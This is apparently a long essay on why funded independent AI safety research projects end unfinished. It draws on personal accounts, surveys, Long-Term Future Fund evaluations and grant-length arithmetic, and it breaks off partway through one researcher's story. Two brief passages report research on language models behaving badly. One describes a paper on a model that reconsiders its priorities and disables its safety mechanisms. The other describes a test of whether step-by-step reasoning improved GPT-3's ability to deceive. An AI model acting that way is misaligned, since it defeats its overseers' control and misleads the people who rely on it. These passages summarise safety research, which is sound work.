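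This explanation partly overlaps with the view that isolation causes the failures, because a mentor who looks at the work every week is also a critic. The two explanations differ over money and preparation. Someone who blames isolation expects a well-prepared researcher with three years of secure funding to go wrong if she has no regular critic, whereas someone who blames the conditions expects her to do much better.

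### Four years in Kagoshima

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), by a programmer who publishes as rmoehn, is an unusually full account of working under such conditions. It describes his four years of trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima, a city in southern Japan where he stayed for family reasons. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. rmoehn had a part-time job for much of the remaining time.

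He changed topic several times. In 2016 he ran experiments at Kagoshima University on interrupting systems that learn by trial and error. In 2017 he started implementing a planning algorithm, hoping to persuade the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, to hire him. The next year he applied to Ought, which was studying how to break hard questions into smaller ones, and improved some of its software though it didn't hire him. He also developed a related program of his own with money from Christiano. After that he read widely, listed 23 possible projects, chose one, studied the basics of machine learning for the third time and ran experiments.

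He needed funding to have time for study, research and travel, and he needed that time to get the results and build the relationships that would win him more funding. In early 2020 AI Safety Camp accepted him for its Toronto programme and chose his proposal for one of its teams, which would have given him collaborators. But he couldn't find the money to support himself from March to May. The Long-Term Future Fund and a similar fund run by the EA Foundation had both turned him down. He thought his results weren't obviously good enough for Christiano to continue, and that he didn't know the right people well enough for them to vouch for him.

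rmoehn kept adding to the post as he reconsidered what had gone wrong. In March 2020 he wrote that his biggest strategic mistake had probably been chasing results and jobs from the start, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 on the basics of machine learning. By December he thought that starting with projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, so that each built on the last. He also wondered whether he should have chosen programming language theory, which already interested him, over machine learning, which seemed more relevant. In May 2021 he added that staying in one area would have let him keep building relationships with the researchers there.

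When a reader asked what would have helped, he said a mentor in early 2016 would have been great. He wanted someone patient who had time for a weekly video call and would set the structure, because he didn't know what structure was good. In hindsight, he thought such a mentor should have noticed that he lacked a foundation in machine learning and told him to study whatever he liked for a year or two.

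This is good evidence that poor conditions can reinforce each other, but it doesn't show that they were the main cause. rmoehn said that nobody except himself should have acted differently. He admitted to a good deal of "dawdling", which he got under control only at the start of 2020. He also knew of a suitable study guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but didn't follow it, and couldn't explain why. His advice to himself changed within nine months, from studying first to doing projects in one area, so it's unclear what a mentor in 2016 would have recommended.

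His account also gives some support to those who blame isolation. He enjoyed software development because he could tell whether a program worked, while research left him "full of doubt" about whether he was doing anything useful. He thought more feedback could fix this, but getting it would again take time and relationships.

### A company with too little money and too little to show

Coordinal Research, whose founder wound it down in 2026, faced some of the same problems. The comparison is imperfect because Coordinal was a company, though a very small one, and the founder had a cofounder for most of its life. It planned to build a platform where a safety researcher could ask for a variation on a published experiment and AI agents would write the code, run it and report back.

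The founder spent much of early 2025 applying for grants without success, while using up about $5,000 of savings a month. An investor then put in $125,000, but more than half had to go to computing and contractors, and the rest couldn't pay two salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area for more than six months. The founder called six-month grant cycles with no contact in between "hostile" to someone living on savings, and suggested that grants too small for the work may do net harm because they keep people trying without giving them enough money to succeed.

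That could well be true of a platform that needs several engineers. It is less plausible for a modest interpretability tool, which one person might finish for $35,000. The harm would come from a grant that is too small for the project, and a funder could avoid it by either paying more or asking for a smaller project.

Money also doesn't explain everything that went wrong at Coordinal. The founder rarely thought anything was ready to show, so they held work back while adding features. The best results came near the end, on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks for AI agents. In about a month, the system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 on a scale adjusted for each task. The computing cost roughly $30,000, less than a quarter of the original investment, and the founder wished they had done this work six to ten months earlier. A friend who tried the platform in February 2026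 couldn't work out how to use it.

A larger grant might have paid for more unseen work. Someone who insisted on seeing a result every month would probably have helped more, and two successive cofounders evidently didn't fill that role. AI companies were also building similar tools faster, a problem that neither money nor advice would have fully solved. Anthropic's Claude Code made one of the founder's early systems redundant. Coefficient Giving eventually declined to fund a one-year budget of $1 million, citing too little research experience. Looking back, the founder thought independent funding with a loose affiliation might have been better than starting an organisation.

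### What other newcomers asked for

The reader who questioned rmoehn was Linda Linsefors, a physicist who was interviewing new and aspiring AI safety researchers. She guessed that many people were in his situation and that most would quit within a few years without better support, but called these wild guesses. In *What is the funding situation for AI Safety?*, she wrote that she had only just started the interviews and wasn't ready to share specific conclusions, but that money could solve some of the problems. She appears never to have published how many people she interviewed or what they told her, so her interviews can't show how common rmoehn's experience was.

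*Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* (2021) contains notes from a separate set of conversations, in which an interviewer named Chris spoke to 16 people, including researchers, organisers and people trying to enter the field. Chris warned that they weren't a random sample. rmoehn, listed as Richard, named money as the biggest barrier and also wanted study guides for different levels and a way to find project partners. Logan, who had a grant to study another researcher's work, wanted one-on-one calls to pass on knowledge that people don't write down. Toon, from a defunct project called RAISE, was unwilling to try research himself because he might waste six months getting nowhere. He thought newcomers needed both direction and a way to pay their bills, and that an hour or two of guidance a week would probably be enough.

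Surveys found similar wishes. Respondents to a 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, wanted to work with someone more experienced, to not need a day job and to have job security. The group's *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses* replied that junior researchers generally don't get job security. In *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel...*, a survey of people in Australia and New Zealand, lack of mentorship scored 3.03 as a barrier, almost the same as lack of well-paid local jobs, at 3.11.

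People can be wrong about what they lack, though. A former organiser at AI Safety Support, commenting on *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field Building Insights*, recalled that between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for help that already existed. That range is very wide and from memory, but even the low end would mean that some newcomers needed help finding existing programmes more than they needed new ones. None of these surveys or interviews compared people who got money or mentors with people who didn't, so they show what newcomers wanted but not whether it would have helped them finish their projects.

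### After the first grant

Adam Shimi had a year's grant and a weekly hour with an experienced researcher, but he worried about what came next. In the discussion under *How to turn money into AI safety?*, he argued that initial funding was quite easy to get but that nobody had a plan for long-term funding outside the big labs. He didn't know whether someone could get a new grant every year for ten years, and he thought doing so would be very stressful.

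Shimi also thought that funding single projects made little sense when people needed at least a year of study before they could do them. After two years of study and research, someone could lose nearly all their prospects in their previous career and might not get funding for a second project that used their new skills. He believed that textbooks and courses were badly needed, but he kept his own efforts to write them small because they would leave him with less research to put in his next application.

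The Long-Term Future Fund's managers knew about the problem. At a public question session held by Bergal and colleagues in December 2020, someone asked what grantees did when their money ran out, since the fund seemed to have renewed few grants to individuals. Adam Gleave pointed to two recent renewals and said that many grants were for career changes or one-off projects, which would not normally need renewal. The fund sometimes forwarded applications to other funders but had no systematic way to find grantees further support. Oliver Habryka said he was "pretty worried" and that the managers hadn't found a great solution.

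Grantees could not rely on moving to a larger funder. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) took questions again, one of its representatives expected that most grantees who applied to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) would either wait many months or be told that it had no time to assess them and that they should try funders like the Long-Term Future Fund.

Short-term posts still seem common. Bene gathered figures from several sources in a 2026 EA Forum comment and found that 21.5% of 647 people who had completed AI safety or governance fellowships had done another such fellowship. Bene compared this with academic postdocs, who also have insecure jobs but usually plan in years, whereas many AI safety fellowships last 9 to 12 weeks or 3 to 5 months. A second fellowship may be useful training, so these figures don't measure failure, but they suggest that repeated applications are a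 normal part of many people's entry into the field.

### Why funders keep grants short

Funders have a good reason to be cautious about giving three-year grants. A short grant limits the loss when the funder has guessed wrong, which makes it easier to fund someone unproven. Gleave said that the fund practised hits-based giving but didn't want to renew projects once they clearly weren't working. Longer grants would give slow, promising projects more time, but they would also prolong hopeless ones.

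How much this check is worth depends on how well the funder can judge unfinished work. Imagine ten people whose projects each take a year, of which four would succeed and six cannot. The funder can either pay for the whole year at once or pay for six months and then decide whom to renew:

| Funding arrangement | Successes | Months of pay | Months of pay per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A full year for everyone | 4 | 120 | 30 |
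| Six months, then renewal for all 4 good projects and no others | 4 | 84 | 21 |
| Six months, then renewal for 3 good projects and 2 hopeless ones | 3 | 90 | 30 |
| Six months, then renewal for 2 good projects and 2 hopeless ones | 2 | 84 | 42 |

If the funder judges projects accurately at six months, short grants are clearly better. But if the funder mistakes half the good projects for bad ones, each success costs 40% more than it would with year-long grants. Even a funder who rejected every hopeless project would have to renew more than about 63% of the good ones for short grants to cost less per success. The table leaves out the time researchers spend on applications, which for rmoehn could take up to a week each.

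The best grant length therefore depends on how soon a project can produce something to judge. A software tool should do something useful within six months. Someone who needs a year of study first, as Shimi and rmoehn thought people often did, will have almost nothing to show by then, so the funder will mostly be judging how well they describe their plans. A funder who wants to support such a person should probably pay for the study separately and judge it by what they have learned.

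Frequent applications may also make research worse. A commenter on *How to turn money into AI safety?* warned that if funders gave the field much more money without knowing what good work looked like, people would learn to please them. Another replied that scarce money could encourage this even more, because each rejected applicant becomes a bit less idealistic and a bit more inclined to guess what funders want. Both could be right, since a researcher with secure funding doesn't have to please anyone for a while, but the prospect of that funding gives applicants a stronger reason to look impressive at the start.

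Funders could instead promise longer support and check on people during it. The same essay describes a hypothetical funder that follows up every week and has a trusted person ready to help, or to step in if things aren't going to plan. That would make the grant's length less important, but it takes far more staff. The Long-Term Future Fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair. If all 263 had been running at once, an hour a week for each would have occupied six or seven full-time people. An hour a month would have needed fewer than two, which seems affordable for a fund that gave away about $9.1 million a year.

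### Where the mentors would come from

Experienced researchers have little time for mentoring. Evan Hubinger told Chris about a programme in which he gave 14 newcomers half an hour each per week, then cut the group to seven and gave them an hour each. Both stages took about seven hours a week, nearly a full working day. He thought newcomers needed these calls because they couldn't learn to think about AI safety just by reading and had to be able to question someone who already understood it.

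Ryan Kidd, co-director of the training programme MATS, believed that a lack of mentorship and training generally limited the supply of new researchers more than a lack of money did. Linsefors, by then an organiser of AI Safety Camp, wasn't so sure, but replied that if he was right, funders should give more money to programmes that provide mentorship and training. Both had an interest in that conclusion because they ran such programmes. Her camp set a much lower bar for its project leaders, which let it take many more participants. The supply of mentors therefore depends partly on how good they have to be.

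Mentors can also narrow a field. One commenter argued that nobody yet understands AI safety well enough to have a standard curriculum, and that a standard supervisor could lead everyone to see the problem the same way. A contributor to Chris's page described a dilemma in which newcomers who follow an expert's suggestions may never find a new approach of their own, but those told to think for themselves usually come up with unsurprising ideas. As a partial solution, the contributor suggested that mentors criticize a proposal by asking for the deepest reason it must fail, so that the newcomer could drop a whole class of bad ideas and come up with something more interesting.

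### Telling bad conditions from independence

John Wentworth seems to be an example of someone working independently under good conditions. One of Chris's interviewees said that Wentworth's earlier work in finance freed him from having to justify his projects to others, although he also took grants. The Long-Term Future Fund credited him with a lot of high-quality work that had influenced leading AI safety researchers. But he may simply be unusually good at research, in which case he might have done well on short grants too.

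A funder could get better evidence by assigning support at random among applicants it was willing to fund. Half would receive a year's money at once, and half would receive six months' money with a chance of renewal. Within each half, some people would also get a weekly call with an experienced researcher. If the longer grants led to more finished projects even without the calls, that would be good evidence that short grants were causing projects to fail. A benefit from the calls alone would be much weaker evidence that missing mentors were to blame, because people who blame isolation would expect it too.

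To test the effect of working independently, the funder would also need a group of similar people working in teams on equally short grants. The conditions would look like the main problem if the teams did as badly as the people working alone, and isolation would if the teams did much better.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If 40% of people on short grants finish their projects and longer grants raise this to 60%, a trial would need roughly 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most funders would take years to make that many comparable research grants. Data from existing grants are a poor substitute, because funders tend to give the longest grants to people they already expect to do well, and mentors choose promising people too.

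## How many funded projects end without a public result

The most direct public evidence on how often these grants come to nothing is a small evaluation from 2021. Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up the people and organisations that the LTFF had supported in November 2018 and April 2019. By then they had had at least two years to produce something an outsider could check. He rated 23 grants:

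| Outcome | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| As good as expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Worse than hoped | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Unsuccessful | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (14%) |
| Very little information | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| All rated grants | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere worked mostly alone and aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and followed up on some of the grants. He didn't rate five other grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest. The project was Ozzie Gooen's idea. The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report lists Gooen as a guest manager, but he took that role after the fund had made the grants Sempere reviewed.

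When a reader asked whose expectations the table referred to, Sempere answered that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's published reasons, or something similarly valuable after a change of plan. He hadn't seen the applications, so he was comparing what he could find online with a fund manager's short description. A modest project that met its goals could therefore score higher than an ambitious one that fell short of its goals but led to more discoveries.

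None of his categories corresponds to an unfinished project. The closest is "very little information", which covers six of the 23 grants and over a third of the money. Those six averaged about $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the other 17. His success ratings don't show whether a project published anything, because someone who published a clear account of a failed idea might count as unsuccessful, and a community organiser could succeed without publishing.

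### How much the missing information matters

The failure rate depends heavily on what happened to the grants that Sempere couldn't rate:

| Assumption | Share of grants that failed | Share of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the six grants with little information failed | 13% | 14% |
| All six failed | 39% | 50% |
| All six failed, and so did the five with a conflict of interest | 50% | 59% |

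These figures leave out the three grants that merely fell short of his hopes. The small sample of 23 grants adds more uncertainty. If the grants were a random selection from many similar ones, the 95% interval around the 13% figure would start at about 5%, and the interval around the 39% figure would end at about 59%.

The success rate is just as uncertain. Eleven grants did at least as well as expected, which is 48% by number, with a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 67%, and 41% by money. Sempere's text gives a success rate of 30 to 40%, lower than either figure, and he doesn't show how he got it. If all six of the little-known grants had succeeded, the rate by number would be 74%.

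Readers disagreed about what the results implied for the fund. Sempere found them intuitively disappointing, although he thought they might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. One commenter instead thought so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. Another excluded the six unknowns and noticed that the rest split almost evenly between pleasant surprises, expected successes and disappointments, which suggested that the managers had predicted well. But excluding the unknowns is safe only if people who leave no trace succeed as often as people who do, which seems unlikely.

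### What Sempere's sample can say about solo research

Much of the sample wasn't alignment research. Sempere published two of his individual ratings, and both were for other kinds of work. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and the nine he released in the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before the grant. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the videos had produced researchers or donors. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere, who doesn't speak Russian, relied on Matyuhin's account that the grant had kept the centre running until 2020, and rated the grant as successful as expected. So at least two of the 11 successes are irrelevant to how often solo research projects produce results.

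Sempere gave some idea of the rest in reply to a reader. He said that individuals pursuing research directions mostly did "legibly well", meaning an outsider could see they had done well. The others seemed to have started with vaguer plans, though he admitted he might be calling their plans vague because they had failed. Conferences and workshops generally took place as promised. Only one of the grants was for upskilling.

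He also said that individuals had done better than organisations. This is slight evidence against the view that working alone causes most failures, but the comparison included few organisations. Grantees who already had experience of the work they proposed did significantly better. This could be because preparation helps, or because the most able people get experience first.

Having very little information about a grantee turned out to be an unreliable sign of failure. Sempere was at first inclined to assume that grantees he couldn't find online had been unsuccessful. When he followed up on some of them, he learned that they had produced work that was unpublished, hard for outsiders to interpret or hard to find. A project with an unpublished result is unfinished, however good the result, but it would be a mistake to count a project as unfinished because its public result is hard to find.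 Sempere doesn't say how many grantees belonged to each group.

Sempere kept most of his ratings in a private document because he worried that publishing them would hurt people who had taken reasonable risks, especially if he was wrong about them. Some of the fund's managers read it and found it useful. A colleague who had also read it thought regular readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum could have guessed most of the ratings. That is reassuring about the grantees those readers knew, but Sempere searched the same sites, so his ratings and the readers' guesses could easily miss the same things.

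### What funders write about earlier grants

Payout reports give some information about results, because a manager who renews a grant usually comments on how the first one went. In the round after August 2019, the LTFF made 15 grants worth $471,000, and Habryka described four of them as continuing earlier support. For three of them, he relied on drafts or testimonials that outsiders couldn't see. Tegan McCaslin, for example, had sent him early drafts of a comparison between evolution and deep learning, which she planned to publish soon, and of work on long-term technological forecasting. He also had testimonials for the fourth, a note-taking program called Roam, but anyone could try the software.

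John Wentworth's first grant, $30,000 for a theory of abstraction, came in the same round. Habryka recommended it largely because Wentworth had been posting his ideas on the Alignment Forum, where anyone could read them and the detailed replies from several leading researchers. Later reports gave less detail. In their report on late 2021, Bergal and colleagues called Wentworth's work consistently impressive and said they were still excited by Adam Shimi's research, but did not name anything that either had produced with the fund's money.

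Most entries in the payout reports are published too early to describe results. One exception, in the same report, is a $27,000 grant for Nick Wilson, a professor of public health, to hire someone to study which islands might survive a catastrophe that blocks out the sun. The managers published that report late enough that the study was complete, and readers could find a long forum post and preprints about it. Entries also became shorter as the fund grew, because the managers had more grants to assess and little time. The managers showed every report to the grantees before publishing it, so they probably wrote less frankly about disappointing work.

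A bigger problem is that managers seldom follow up on grants they don't renew. In a hypothetical programme of 100 research grants, 50 lead to a public result. Twenty of those 50 researchers win a renewal, but only two of the other 50 do. Anyone who judged the programme by its renewals would find that 20 of 22 researchers, or 91%, had produced a public result, when the true figure was 50%. The actual numbers could be very different, but any funder who prefers to renew successful researchers will create this bias.

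Privacy hides other results. In late 2021, two grantees asked for no public report. The fund did publish an entry for $90,000 to someone with a strong record in alignment who planned to work independently for six months. This was clearly solo alignment research, but outsiders can't look for the result because the grantee is anonymous. Grantees also withdrew from three approved grants worth $102,000 in the same period, and anyone who mistook those approvals for payments could wrongly count the projects as failures.

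### Researchers who rarely post online

In 2019, one reader noticed that most people who had received LTFF money for independent AI safety research that April and August had little or no online presence. The reader could think of only two exceptions, Alexander Turner and David Manheim, and wondered why the fund wasn't choosing people who wrote interesting posts about AI safety on LessWrong.

A manager replied that he was usually excited when an active poster applied, but that few did. Some grantees had come to the fund through another manager, Alex Zhu, who had met many people interested in alignment. A commenter added that most alignment researchers posted little or nothing on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. If so, a web search in those years would have understated the whole field's output, including that of researchers with jobs.

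One of the active posters suggested that people who post a lot may be more isolated than average, because someone with colleagues can get feedback by talking to them. If so, comparisons based on web searches could favour isolated researchers. A search would miss a result that a well-connected researcher shared only with six people who understand it, but would find a similar result that an isolated researcher posted because she had nobody to tell.

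The same commenter disapproved of funded researchers who kept their work to themselves. In the commenter's experience, writing an idea up properly was slow and laborious, but nobody else could build on the idea otherwise. The commenter made an exception for researchers and institutions that had earned trust through good alignment work. That exception seems reasonable for a funder deciding whom to support, but it doesn't help a newcomer find out whether someone has already tried an idea.

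### How the Long-Term Future Fund checked on its grantees

In 2019, a reader asked how the fund planned to follow up on its grants. A manager replied that he would like to do it but nobody had time. He had considered hiring someone half-time to check on grantees and help with the payout reports. In the meantime, he would rely on renewal reviews. He expected many grantees to reapply, and thought he would judge their work more carefully when a new grant depended on it.

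This plan gave the managers information when they most needed it, but it would have missed the people most likely to have left something unfinished, those who took a job, lost interest or were too embarrassed to apply again.

The fund later collected more information than it published. In 2024 a manager said that grantees submitted progress reports every six months, and that many contacted the fund when they felt they had underperformed or wanted to stop early. Some asked to use the money for something else, and others offered to return it. The fund therefore knew about at least some stalled projects that left no public record. The manager's account suggests that embarrassment doesn't always stop people from admitting a problem, at least to the funder.

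Managers sometimes tied payment to progress. In 2021 the LTFF co-funded a $106,000 grant for research into improving people's productivity and safety. The funders paid half upfront and withheld the rest until they received a satisfactory progress report after six months. The manager who spoke in 2024 said that agreeing on concrete criteria for such payments could easily double the time it took to assess an application. He was also reluctant to reclaim money for poor progress unless both sides had agreed in advance on what counted as satisfactory.

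Outsiders repeatedly asked the fund to publish more about its results. An entrant in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism reported EA Funds had received about $50 million and made hundreds of grants without publishing any assessments of how they turned out. In 2023 someone at the LTFF said evaluations of past grants were under way, especially of upskilling grants. The fund was trying to have outside groups do most of the evaluations, to reduce bias and make the results easier to share, and hoped to have more concrete data within a few months.

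According to one manager, by 2024 the fund had commissioned some evaluation work but was unhappy with the results, and finding a better approach would probably be a priority for the following six months. Another said he was sad about the lack of public retrospectives and would make them a high priority if he had more time.

Those comments were a reply to a critic who had searched the fund's grants and found many that seemed to have produced little. The critic mentioned independent researchers whose proposals had not led to published papers, but gave no count and described only one case in detail, a company that had received $100,000 to develop a video game. Published papers are also a poor test in a field where many people post their results on LessWrong. One of the managers asked for the critic's list so that he could compare it with the internal progress reports. That comparison would have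 been a good check on both the critic and the fund, because it would have shown how often projects with no apparent public result had reported results privately.

The fund closed without publishing such a comparison. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* says that the fund's successor has a different team and has not yet been evaluated by Giving What We Can. The new team's results will therefore reveal little about how often the old fund's projects went unfinished, and the old progress reports are still the best source.

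### Careers are easier to check than projects

The LTFF's upskilling grants look better when judged by what the grantees did next. An EA Forum commenter looked up about 18 recipients of the fund's early-career grants and judged that at least 14 were doing work clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or global catastrophic risks. The commenter couldn't quickly find out what the other four were doing and hadn't emailed them.

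That is 78%, but the check took less than 20 minutes, or about a minute per person. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 55% to 91%. The commenter didn't explain how they chose the 18. If they looked up the names they remembered, the result is probably too high, because people who stay in a field are easier to remember.

Another commenter pointed out that anyone who wins such a grant has already beaten many other applicants, so these people were unusually likely to find relevant work. This makes it hard to credit the fund for their careers. Some would probably have entered the field anyway, perhaps a year later.

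The check was about careers, so it can't show how many projects went unfinished. Bryce Cai, the grantee who left interpretability for biosecurity, would count as a success in this check but as an unfinished project in a search for write-ups. Career outcomes are a fair measure of an upskilling grant, but they aren't enough for a research grant, because without a write-up the next person to try the same idea can't find out what happened.

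### What happens when a funder asks everyone

The blogger Scott Alexander runs ACX Grants, a programme that funds work in many fields. For *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, published in 2025, he asked grantees from two rounds to report on their progress. Most of their projects had nothing to do with AI, and many of the grantees ran organisations or worked at universities. They are therefore a rough comparison group for independent alignment researchers, useful mainly for estimating how often grantees in an ordinary programme fail to report back.

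Alexander received no update on 17 of 73 projects. These were 13 of the 40 projects (33%) in the round three years earlier and 4 of the 33 (12%) in the round one year earlier. Grantees may lose touch over time, but the two rounds also differed in other ways. Some of the silence was accidental, since many people told him his request had gone to their spam folder.

In 14 of the 17 cases, Alexander could still point to an earlier update or other sign of what had happened. One silent team had published many papers. A journal had published two dozen articles before it closed. Someone with a grant to get started in AI safety research was now running the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. Alexander had nothing to report for only three of the 73 projects, or 4%.

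This is far lower than the 26% of grants on which Sempere found very little information. The kind of grantee probably explains part of the gap, because a company or laboratory usually has a website, while someone who works on theory at home may not. Alexander also wrote to every grantee, whereas Sempere relied mainly on searches. If Sempere had written to all 23 LTFF grantees, several might not have ended up in the "very little information" category.

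Having information about a project doesn't mean it produced a public result. One of the 14 was a barely active wiki. Three other grantees were in touch with Alexander but wanted to keep the details private. He also found results hard to judge. He was most ambivalent about his science grants, because many had led to papers but he couldn't tell whether the papers had changed anything.

### What a better count would require

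A funder could estimate the share of unfinished projects from a random sample of 100 research grants to individuals, excluding upskilling grants. Two years after each grant ran out, it would ask the recipient for a link to any public account of the work, then search for the work of those who didn't reply. At two hours per grant, this would take about five weeks of full-time work. The estimate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, compared with roughly 20 for a sample of 23.

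Without the search, the estimate could be wrong by as much as 33 percentage points if a third of the researchers didn't reply, as in Alexander's older round. The funder could publish only the totals, as Sempere did for most of his ratings, so that nobody would be labelled a failure in public.

Money doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle to evaluating grants. In the discussion with the LTFF's critic, one commenter thought a fund should spend about 2 to 8% of its budget on evaluation. Another suggested spending 2% on an outside evaluator, and thought a very competent person could do a pretty good review in four to six months for $60,000. Two percent of everything the LTFF gave away would have been about $700,000, or roughly $850 per grant, enough to pay for much more than a quick search. But commenters also said that donors rarely want to pay for evaluation, and the fund's managers were short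 of time even when they had money.

In the discussion of Sempere's results, someone proposed leaving evaluation to volunteers and paying $2,000 for any evaluation that got more than 120 points from EA Forum readers, whatever it concluded. The proposer knew that people could game this. It would also favour evaluations of interesting grants, but counting the projects that end without a public result requires looking up the dull ones too.

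### Short reports of failed projects

Only the researchers can fix this problem, by writing something down when a project fails. A paragraph is enough, as an example from Alexander's updates shows. One grantee had hoped to influence how the World Health Organization chooses strains for flu vaccines, but decided this wasn't feasible after attending its meetings and a global influenza conference. People there thought the change might make the public more hesitant about vaccines, and that this risk outweighed a distant benefit. Anyone with the same plan would want to read that account before starting.

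A report can also be too short to help. Another of Alexander's grantees, who was studying how the brain represents precision, found that the project would take more work than the programme could fund, so he moved on to something else and returned the money. Alexander praised his honesty, and the funder benefited from it. But the published entry doesn't explain what made the project so hard, so it gives other neuroscientists only a general warning to be careful.

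rmoehn (the programmer in Kagoshima) and the founder of Coordinal Research have each written at much greater length about years of work that didn't turn out as they had hoped, including their own mistakes. Few people will want to do that, and a funder doesn't need to ask for it. For a technical project, it would usually be enough to say what the researcher tried and what happened.

Researchers might find it easier to publish an account of their project if they agreed to do so before they knew the result. In 2019 the LTFF gave Chris Chambers $36,635 to promote a similar idea in scientific publishing, called Registered Reports, in which journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows its results. The aim was to reduce publication bias, the tendency to publish exciting results and leave out disappointing ones. A funder could ask grant applicants to promise a one-page public account whatever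 happens, and withhold a small final payment until they post it.

One commenter proposed automating this by sending grantees a form that showed what they had written in their application and asked how well they had met their goals, with random checks to encourage honesty. Another commenter doubted that anyone could trust such self-assessments, though they might be better than nothing. That worry is fair when researchers judge their own success, but it matters much less for counting write-ups, because the form could ask for a link that anyone could check.

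## Whether the same researchers do better with colleagues

People who work alone differ from people with jobs in ways unrelated to solitude. Employers usually reject most applicants, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund at one point approved more than half of the applications it considered seriously. If employees finish more projects, their employer may have hired people who finish things. Comparing the same researcher's work alone and with colleagues mostly removes this problem, because her talent and background stay roughly the same.

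An alignment researcher typically works alone as a beginner and joins others later, when she knows more and often has a different task, so any difference in her work may also reflect those changes. Medical researchers who try two treatments on the same patient usually choose the order at random, because patients change over time and the first treatment may still be working when the second begins, but nobody randomizes when an alignment researcher gets colleagues.

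An independent researcher may look for company because her work is going badly, which would make company seem helpful even if it did nothing. Suppose each month of her work is equally likely to be good or bad, whatever she does, and she signs up for a course after two bad months. Half the people in her position would have a good month next, and many of them would credit the course.

### An autumn alone and a month in London

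James Lucassen worked on contract for a project at MIRI until September 2023. When it ended, he no longer knew what kind of research would make AI safe. As he understood it, MIRI believed that its own research was hard and terrible but that nobody else's had a chance. He agreed about MIRI's research but wasn't convinced about everyone else's, so he set out to settle the matter by reading, thinking, writing and talking to many people.

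He foresaw that this could take forever, so he planned to stop and reconsider at the end of September. When the date came he still had no answer, but he decided that he needed only a little more thinking and set no new deadline. For two more months he mapped out disagreements and wrote dialogues with himself while his productivity "slowly ground to a halt". He was upset and embarrassed about how little he had done, so he no longer wanted to talk to people, and he began to dread sitting down at his desk. Whenever he resolved to just make a decision, he didn't know which one to make. He never published a summary of this work, though he was later preparing a post on the views he had reached. He mentioned no grant for these months, so they may not have cost a funder anything.

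His account is good first-hand evidence that embarrassment can cut a stuck researcher off from the people who might help. He had sensibly set a deadline and planned to talk to others, but nobody else was holding him to either.

He couldn't work out which skills his future research would need, so he decided on his own to learn whatever people were offering to teach, and began applying for places. In January 2024 he flew to London for ARENA, an intensive machine learning engineering course that lasts about a month and is for people who want to work on AI safety. Participants program in pairs and share a building with researchers from several safety organisations.

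Lucassen easily worked ten-hour days there and had a lot of fun. While explaining his half-formed ideas to other participants, he sometimes found a better way to put them, and by the middle of the month they had become a research question. Mikita Balesni, who worked in the same building for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, offered to spend a weekend coding with him. They built a rough prototype, which showed that the experiment could work and what to try next. On 1 February 2024, less than four weeks after arriving, Lucassen posted the idea as *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*.

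He then ran the project through SPAR, a part-time programme in which someone with a research plan supervises less experienced people for about three months. He chose a team of four from the applicants SPAR sent him. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024), which kept the title of the post, describes how a language model that steps back from a task and reconsiders its priorities might disable the mechanisms meant to keep it safe. The paper also presents preliminary tests for two risk factors.

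Lucassen gave ARENA most of the credit for the turnaround, but other things had changed too. In the autumn he had been trying to decide which overall approach to alignment could work, whereas he came to London to practise engineering. He thought the relief of no longer having to answer that big question also helped. The project also drew on his earlier work, since he hoped its results would help him choose between MIRI's kind of research and other kinds. Two of the eight people he thanked for comments on the post, Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett, were former teammates from MIRI. Many of the ideas he later put in order through conversation may have come from the lonely months.

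Having a team didn't stop him from avoiding unpleasant questions, either. During the first round of SPAR, he avoided asking whether a large piece of the work was useless, so he kept working from broken assumptions for far too long. His team often had to wait for him to make decisions. He also felt some pressure to include everyone's work in the final write-up, which made it harder to change direction than if he had been working alone and could discard a bad month's work without disappointing anyone.

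He managed a second round of SPAR much better, and during it he got a job in AI security at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. He had a team both times, so the improvement came with practice.

### A collaborator who changed the task

Jay Bailey's *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes three periods of working with other people, which went very differently. Bailey, a software engineer who had already had an upskilling grant, joined MATS (then SERI MATS) to work under Owain Evans, a language model researcher, but the projects weren't ready when the participants arrived. While they waited, he and another participant tested whether making GPT-3 reason step by step improved its ability to deceive. It did, and they wrote up the result within two days. Evans asked them not to publish it because he feared it would help people build more capable systems.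 Bailey disagreed but left the result unpublished, and he took less initiative afterwards.

He next tried a two-week research sprint in interpretability, as part of an application to return to MATS. His partner was quick and already had an idea. Because of the time difference, the partner's working day came first, so Bailey always felt a day behind. After a week the partner, who had done most of the work, suggested that they continue separately. Bailey didn't know what to do on his own and gave up within days. He concluded that interpretability research didn't suit him, but he had already accepted six months of funding to do it, from a source he didn't name.

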